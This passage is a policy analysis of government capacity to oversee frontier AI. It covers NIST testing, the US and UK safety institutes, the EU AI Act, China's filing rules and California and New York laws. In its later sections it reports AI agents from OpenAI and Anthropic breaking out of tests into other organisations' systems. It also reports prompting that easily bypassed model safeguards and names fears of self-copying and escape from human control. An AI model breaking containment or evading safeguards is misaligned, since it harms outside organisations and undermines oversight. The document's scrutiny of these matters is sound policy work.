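The United States and Britain both announced safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. NIST, which took charge of the American institute, had more than twenty years' experience testing commercial AI products. Britain had no comparable agency and had begun recruiting a team only that summer. Britain was still faster than the United States, which suggests that a shortage of expertise was not what held governments back.

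### Face recognition tests

NIST has helped test commercial face recognition software since 2000. A developer packages its algorithm with a standard interface and sends it to NIST, which runs it on its own computers using photographs the developer has never seen, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name. Taking part is free and voluntary.

The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so a developer could make either error rate look good by letting the other get worse. NIST prevents this by setting every product to the same rate of false matches and comparing how many true matches each one misses.

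NIST's face recognition tests gave buyers and officials facts they could not have got from sales brochures. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent four years earlier. The study of demographic differences that Whittlestone and Clark cited as a government success covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-one matching, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

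The American government therefore had a working method for testing private companies' AI long before ChatGPT, run by NIST, an agency with no power to regulate those companies. NIST still uses the same approach, and in July 2026 it announced a platform that grades AI models on data reserved for the purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Face recognition is much easier to test than a dangerous capability. NIST knows beforehand whether two photographs show the same person, but nobody can look up how much a language model would help someone make a poison. Voluntary testing also misses companies that decline to take part. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to American police forces, did not submit its software for NIST's 2019 study, and said its cloud service did not suit the test. OpenAI also offered GPT-3 through the cloud, so NIST would have needed either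 a different procedure or the company's help to test it.

### From an executive order to a risk framework

NIST's general work on AI standards began with Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019. The order was mainly about keeping America ahead in AI, but it also required NIST to write a plan for federal involvement in technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST delivered the plan that August, within the 180 days allowed. The plan named nine areas that needed standards, including safety and risk management. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the plan called for more expertise and coordination on standards within federal agencies, and for research on how to build trustworthiness into standards.

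Congress then made this work a statutory task through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect on 1 January 2021 and added a section on AI to NIST's founding law. The section required NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework within two years and allowed it to support research on the safety of AI systems, including how to control them and how well they withstand attack. Congress authorised $64 million for the work in the first year, rising to nearly $94 million in 2025, although an authorisation only caps funding and does not provide it.

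When the Act came, Congress was already paying attention to AI in general. *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar, 2022) counted 130 AI bills proposed in 2021, up from one in 2015. Few of those bills concerned catastrophic risks.

NIST followed its concept paper of December 2021 with drafts in March and August 2022 and the finished framework in January 2023. According to NIST, it also reflects the principles in Trump's December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI. The framework sorts an organisation's work on risk into four functions:

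- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- **Map:** work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track the risks found.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about those risks, including whether to go ahead.

### What NIST wrote about catastrophe

In its concept paper, NIST raised the possibility of catastrophic risks to society almost a year before ChatGPT was released. It wrote that addressing these risks should include considering unlikely events with very large consequences and the alignment of increasingly powerful AI systems (whether they do what people intend).

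In June 2022 Anthony Barrett and three colleagues published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, which proposed ways for NIST to develop this idea. They wanted organisations to consider catastrophic outcomes when assessing a system's impact, and to consider how people might misuse it as well as its intended uses. Their proposal included suggested wording and relied on a tool that the government was already building.

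NIST went some way in that direction. Its second draft, published three months before ChatGPT was released, advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if catastrophic risks were present, until they had reduced the risks enough. The final version kept this advice with small changes. The largest companies did not promise to pause dangerous models until the Seoul summit of 2024.

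The advice was voluntary, however, and NIST did not explain how to recognise a catastrophic risk. The final framework covered general-purpose models only briefly. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST noted that it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, because they can have emergent properties. The framework did not list dangerous capabilities to test for. A developer that followed it in early 2023 would have had a sensible process for dealing with risks, but would have needed other sources to identify the risks that worried governments by the autumn.

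NIST filled part of this gap in July 2024 with a profile, requested by Biden's order, that applies the framework to generative AI. The profile suggests just over 200 actions and covers twelve risks, including the risk that a model could make it easier to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST judged from the available evidence that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. The profile explicitly leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, so it covers loss of control less fully than the 2021 concept paper.

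The new safety institute covered dangerous capabilities in separate draft guidance, published on the same day as the profile. It advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and make sure they could manage it before release. The difference between this guidance and the 2022 drafts is the best evidence of what was missing before ChatGPT. NIST already had a process for managing AI risk and had mentioned catastrophe, but it did not set out specific dangers and tests for general-purpose models until about nine months after an office was given that job.

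### An institute without a founding law

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST without a new statute. Biden's order directed NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for testing AI but did not mention an institute. NIST could rely on its general authority over measurement and on the section Congress had added in 2021.

In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators tried to give the institute, by then called a centre, a firmer basis. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would place the centre in NIST's founding law, immediately after the 2021 section. It would also set the centre's name in law. Officials changed the name again that autumn.

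The institute worked with outsiders through another old legal tool. In November 2023 NIST invited companies, universities and campaign groups to join a research consortium, and more than 200 organisations had joined by February 2024. Members signed cooperative research agreements, which federal laboratories have been able to use since 1986. Under such an agreement, both the company and the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment, but only the company can contribute money.

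The institute's main weakness was a lack of money. In March 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million, about as much as a handful of senior AI researchers could earn at a large company. NIST still recruited some people with unusual expertise, including Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety in April 2024. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself.

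The American institute made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to research and testing, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave the institute access to important new models before and after release, and did not depend on any law passed after 2022. That November, a year after its launch, the institute published joint tests of an Anthropic model with its British counterpart.

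Nearly everything about the institute was therefore reused or adapted: the agency, its legal authority, its cooperative agreements, and the practice of testing products that companies volunteered. In 2022, NIST lacked people who knew how to test language models for dangerous capabilities, and it had not been instructed to find them.

### Britain's taskforce

Britain acknowledged the risk from advanced AI well before it built anything to deal with it. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said the government took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human abilities that pursues goals people did not intend. The strategy promised to improve the government's awareness of AI safety but did not create an office to test models. Nothing prevented ministers from creating one, since they can set up a unit inside a department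 without legislation as long as Parliament has voted the money.

Ministers said the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023 followed the example of the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had led the Vaccine Taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. It could commit money to vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. The AI taskforce copied much of this arrangement. Ian Hogarth, who chaired it from June, was also an investor and also reported to the prime minister. He had recently called in the *Financial Times* for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI".

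The two taskforces were alike only in how they were organised. The Vaccine Taskforce mainly bought products that companies were already developing, whereas Hogarth had to build a research group inside the civil service. In April ministers had talked as much about helping Britain build and use foundation models as about making them safe, but by September Hogarth's taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and safety research was its main job.

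Hogarth wrote that month that the technology department had employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, as research director, and David Krueger, who worked on AI safety at Cambridge. In October Jade Leung, who had helped catalogue the American government's powers over AI in 2021, joined from OpenAI. The taskforce also hired outside organisations, including the Alignment Research Center, and put the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on its advisory board.

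Britain's AI Safety Institute had less secure access to models than to people. In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. But he had no way to enforce this, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the institute test models before release.

The institute nevertheless published results in May 2024 from tests of five unnamed models. Several could answer questions about chemistry and biology at the level of someone with a doctorate. They could do hacking exercises meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with ones for university students. The safeguards on all five were easy to bypass with prompting. The institute had also publicly released Inspect, a software tool for running such tests. By then the institute employed more than thirty technical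 staff.

Britain already had useful expertise in its intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, and it borrowed testing methods from companies and charities. It had to build the team, the software and the relationships with developers itself, which took about a year. It had nothing like NIST, but the prime minister's interest and £100 million made up for that.

It is harder to say whether this would have worked in 2021. Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI already employed suitable people, but fewer researchers had any experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and some of those who joined in 2023 did so because recent models had alarmed them. A taskforce set up in 2021 would probably have been smaller and less skilled. But it would have been testing GPT-3, so it would have had less to do, and it would have had time to learn.

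### How well agencies had carried out earlier orders

The best evidence that the American government lacked capacity before ChatGPT is Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022). It appeared on 20 December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers did most of their searching between late October and mid-November, so their findings describe the government almost exactly at this report's cut-off date.

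In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a later version of the same study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined President Trump's 2019 and 2020 executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They went through all three texts line by line, listed 45 requirements for officials, and looked for public evidence that officials had met them. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

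| Law | Requirements | Carried out | Not carried out | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

(The paper gives percentages for each law, and these are the whole numbers that fit them. Its text puts the number carried out at 11 in one place, but its own percentages require 12.)

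Lawrence and colleagues also checked whether agencies had published the lists of AI uses that the 2020 order required. Of the 220 agencies the order might cover, 168 had neither published their own list nor been included in a parent department's. Even among the 37 largest parent agencies, 21 had no list. NIST published a list, but it contained no AI uses, which the researchers found questionable.

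The researchers could see only what was public, so the 26 unclear requirements may include work that agencies did but did not publish. The 2020 order did not specify whether an agency with no AI had to file an empty list, so some of the 168 may have thought they had nothing to do. That ambiguity does not excuse the four missed requirements of the AI in Government Act, all of which had deadlines. One was a plan, due in May 2021, to create a civil service job category for AI specialists.

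Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership. They cite an estimate that less than 2 per cent of those who completed machine learning doctorates in 2020 went into government, compared with 60 per cent who went into industry. This supports the view that the government would have struggled to do more about AI in 2022, even with the legal authority to do so.

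But a lack of committed leadership is not really a lack of tools. An agency head who sees an AI list as paperwork will not assign anyone to write it, which from outside looks the same as having nobody to assign. The researchers recommended that senior officials at the White House and in agencies take charge. The tasks in the study were also spread across the whole government, while testing frontier models needs one good team.

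NIST did better than most agencies. The study counts NIST's 2019 standards plan among the requirements carried out. (It leaves out the National AI Initiative Act because an advisory committee already had the job of tracking it.) NIST finished the risk framework less than four weeks after Congress's deadline, while the White House budget office was about 16 months late with its guidance on regulating AI. The United States was generally short of capacity, but the agency it eventually chose for the safety institute was among those that could finish work close to on time.

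### The institutes since 2025

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not abolish the American institute, because the order had not created it. Its staff waited several months to learn its future. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement would rename the institute but leave its responsibilities largely unchanged. When Lutnick announced the change in June, he instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact for testing within the government. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of its "core mission".

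The centre continued testing, and on a larger scale. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for classified work.

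The centre's position then deteriorated quickly. In April 2026 the government had hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt may not have covered Chinese models, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

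That page also shows the centre's third name in three years. In the autumn of 2026 the federal government replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some experts quoted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) thought the new term more aspirational than accurate. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include models that copy themselves or escape human control, two of the fears behind Biden's order.

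In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians might alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

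Some of the work it could have done went instead to the National Security Agency, whose director, under Trump's order of June 2026, both sets the classified standard for a model's hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department check the standards. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House had not released its testing framework to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy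 is easier to justify for tests of hacking than for most others, because a published test can also serve as a list of useful attacks.

The British institute has been more stable. It survived a change of governing party in July 2024. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. It has also kept publishing. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

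Neither institute began with a statute, so the lack of one cannot explain why they fared so differently. Money and consistent support from ministers matter more. The lack of a statute did make both institutes quick to set up, and it left the American one easy to rename, redirect and silence. A law might have protected its publications, for example by requiring regular public reports, but a law is no guarantee, given how agencies treated the AI in Government Act.

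The Senate bill of 2026 would have left the centre dependent on companies. The centre would have assessed AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", as NIST has always done with face recognition software. A developer could still have refused to let the government test its model.

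## Where legislatures and regulators wrote new rules

A law can require developers to do things they could otherwise refuse to do. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on general-purpose models since 2023, and China's regulators have issued binding rules. The new statutes are the best evidence that governments lacked the tools they needed, because legislators rarely spend years on a law when an existing one is adequate.

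### Europe began with product safety

The EU has long required manufacturers of toys, lifts and machinery to check their products against safety requirements, keep technical records and attach a CE mark. National authorities can make them withdraw or recall a dangerous product. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) applied this method to "specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels of risk. For example, software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was minimal-risk.

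A system's level depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) points out that general-purpose systems lack a particular purpose. A company selling software to prioritise emergency patients would have had to show that it was safe for that job. OpenAI sold GPT-3 for no particular job, so it would have had nothing to check, even if a customer later used the model to prioritise patients. A level based on intended purpose would also not reflect misuse, such as helping to make a weapon, because no company would list that as a purpose.

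The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The member states noticed this gap in the Council of the EU well before ChatGPT. In November 2021, a Slovenian draft would have exempted the makers of general-purpose systems from most of the Act unless they sold them for a high-risk use. France reversed this in a text that officials discussed on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The final version is in the Council's *General approach* (2022), dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) is therefore wrong to attribute the Council's general-purpose category to the "ChatGPT frenzy".

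The Council proposed to solve the problem of purpose by redefining "intended purpose" for general-purpose systems to mean any possible high-risk use. Once the Commission had adapted the requirements for high-risk products, a developer whose system could serve such a use would have had to meet similar ones and give information to companies building on its system. The Council also wanted EU testing facilities and a pool of independent experts to help with enforcement.

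These rules would have done little about catastrophic risk. A developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it acted in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. A developer that didn't exclude those uses would have checked its own compliance. The high-risk uses were ones such as hiring and policing, so nothing required a developer to find out whether its model could help with a biological weapon. BusinessEurope, an industry lobby, still objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of an approach based on the risks of particular uses. It had a point, and negotiators eventually gave these models a separate set of rules.

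### What negotiators added in 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, regardless of what products other companies built with them. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, combined this proposal with the Council's own approach. It proposed some duties for every general-purpose model and more for those with "systemic risk". A model would be presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or had more than 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

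Both numbers had recent precedents. Biden had used 10²⁶ in his order four weeks earlier, and the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 used 10,000 business users to help identify dominant platforms. In the final text, negotiators cut the compute threshold to 10²⁵ and made the number of business users one factor among several. By outside estimates, the lower threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while 10²⁶ would have covered no model that existed at the time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU also counts compute broadly, including what a developer uses for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

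Under the final Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission enforces these duties through a new AI Office. It set up the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the Act became law, so it needed a statute only to give the office its powers.

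Many of those powers resemble ones the EU already had. The Digital Services Act, in force since 16 November 2022, makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks", and lets the Commission demand information from them and fine them up to 6 per cent of turnover. But that Act covers platforms, and no EU law gave the Commission similar powers over model developers, so all of developers' duties under the AI Act rest on new authority. The classes below describe where each tool came from.

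| Element | Closest tool before ChatGPT | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal and recall | National powers over unsafe products | Adapted |
| Information demands and fines based on turnover | The Commission's powers over large platforms | Adapted |
| Technical records and information for companies building on a model | Product law and the Council's 2022 text | Adapted |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | The duty on large platforms | Adapted |
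| Compulsory evaluation and adversarial testing of models | Voluntary testing by developers | New |
| The 10²⁵ threshold | Published methods for counting compute, but no legal threshold | Adapted, from Biden's order |
| The AI Office | None for general-purpose models | New |

One existing European law, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, did apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used it to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing among other things the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. This is limited evidence against the claim that no law applied to such developers, since the authority could not have used a privacy law to block a model on the grounds that it might help terrorists.

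### Enforcement in 2026

The duties on model developers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also penalise misleading answers and refusal to give access to a model. Before giving an order, the Commission normally holds talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

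Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests, but Cornelißen reports that most were not already in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests.

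OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their models broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to file a compulsory report on one such incident in May, which involved the software library RubyGems. By October the EU was investigating both companies over their agents' hacking, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No fine or recall under the EU's AI rules is known so far.

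It is unclear how far the Commission's powers extend to models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", organised around placing products on the market. The negotiating note of November 2023 had explicitly left out research and prototyping before release. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. The final wording gives that reading some support, because it requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's "development", which the November draft did not mention. But a recall is of little use when a model is not yet on the market.

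The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission can raise the threshold, and it may have to if the unit does not grow.

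### China extended its filing system

China's rules for generative AI rely much more heavily on existing tools. In November 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the police ministry issued rules for online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These services had to assess their own security and send the authorities a report.

The regulator added an algorithm registry in March 2022. Services of the same kind had to file details, including the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch. Its rules cover five types of algorithm, including "generation and synthesis". In August 2022 the regulator published the first 30 filings, from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

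The deep synthesis rules followed on 25 November 2022, the same day as the Council's text in Brussels. They are best known for requiring labels on deepfakes, but they also cover text, including question-and-answer dialogue. They extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to other services. So before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China had already issued rules that would apply to a chatbot like it.

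The generative AI measures of August 2023 extended the same tools. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment under existing rules and file their algorithms under the 2022 registry rules. The measures also impose duties with less precedent, such as using training data and foundation models from lawful sources and setting clear rules for data labelers.

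In practice, officials turned filing into something close to a licence. Companies generally had to complete a more demanding registration before offering large models to the public. Under a technical document of February 2024, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

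The regulators reused filing and assessment duties that already applied to online services, and adapted the test standard. They needed no new statute because they relied on existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. This is strong evidence against the legal version of the lack-of-levers explanation, at least for China. But the tests mainly concerned political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer their models to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without filing anything under the measures.

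### California and New York

American states had no equivalent system to extend. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they started training a model, to have a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their cost and size rather than by whether companies used them in risky settings.

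Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
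| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow | Write, publish and follow |
| Ban on release | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

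SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, which was previously voluntary. Developers still write their own plans, but California can fine those that don't follow them. A developer that makes a significant change to its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Zhu found that companies often changed their voluntary plans without announcing it, and this rule addresses that problem. However, a developer can still weaken its plan if it publicly explains why.

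### What earlier law could not require

Governments could have obtained some of what these statutes require by using older powers. Section 705, for example, would probably have let Washington ask about safety incidents. But at least four duties or protections had no adequate basis in earlier law:

- **Publishing a safety plan and following it.** Under section 705 a company reports to the government in confidence, and the government can't make it keep to its plans.
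- **Reducing a catastrophic risk.** The AI Act makes developers act on the systemic risks they find, whereas Biden's order only made them report what they had done.
- **Withdrawing a model from domestic users because it is dangerous.** The AI Act allows this in Europe. American export law applies only where there is a foreign recipient.
- **Protecting employees who warn of lawful but dangerous conduct.** California's general whistleblower law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for safety incidents who report a serious catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

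SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases would have been a fifth. These gaps support the explanation that policymakers lacked legal levers, more for controlling developers than for getting information about them.

### Why durability matters

Statutes are also harder to undo than executive orders. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which ended the duty to report large training runs. Repealing SB 53 would normally require a vote in both houses of California's legislature and the governor's signature. Repealing the AI Act would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states.

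A statute can still change. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, but it kept the timetable for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Congress could override the state laws. Revoking an executive order also does not undo everything done under it, since the guidance NIST had published survived.

Penalties differ even more than durability. Refusing to answer under section 705 carries a maximum fine of $10,000. Under the AI Act, a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of €600 million. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation is small for such a company, but the law is clear about what counts as a violation. Biden's lawyers had to connect questions about self-replication to national defence, whereas California's attorney general only has to show that a developer did not do what SB 53 requires. A company could still argue that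 the requirement is unconstitutional, for example because it compels speech.

The lack of lasting laws with serious penalties does not explain why governments left weaker tools unused. Biden's officials used section 705 of the Defense Production Act in 2023 even though a later president could revoke the order, and officials could have done the same in 2021. People who think governments lacked the tools they needed can use this history to argue that only lasting laws with serious penalties would have made much difference, and that outside China no such laws existed in 2022. They may be right about what works best.

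The EU's history counts even more clearly against this argument. In April 2021, ten months after GPT-3's release, the Commission was already writing a lasting law with large fines. It could have included duties for the developers of general-purpose models, but it left such models out, and the Council's first response was to exempt them. Nobody in 2021 could have written detailed rules for testing them. The negotiators of 2023 still could not, so they left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025.
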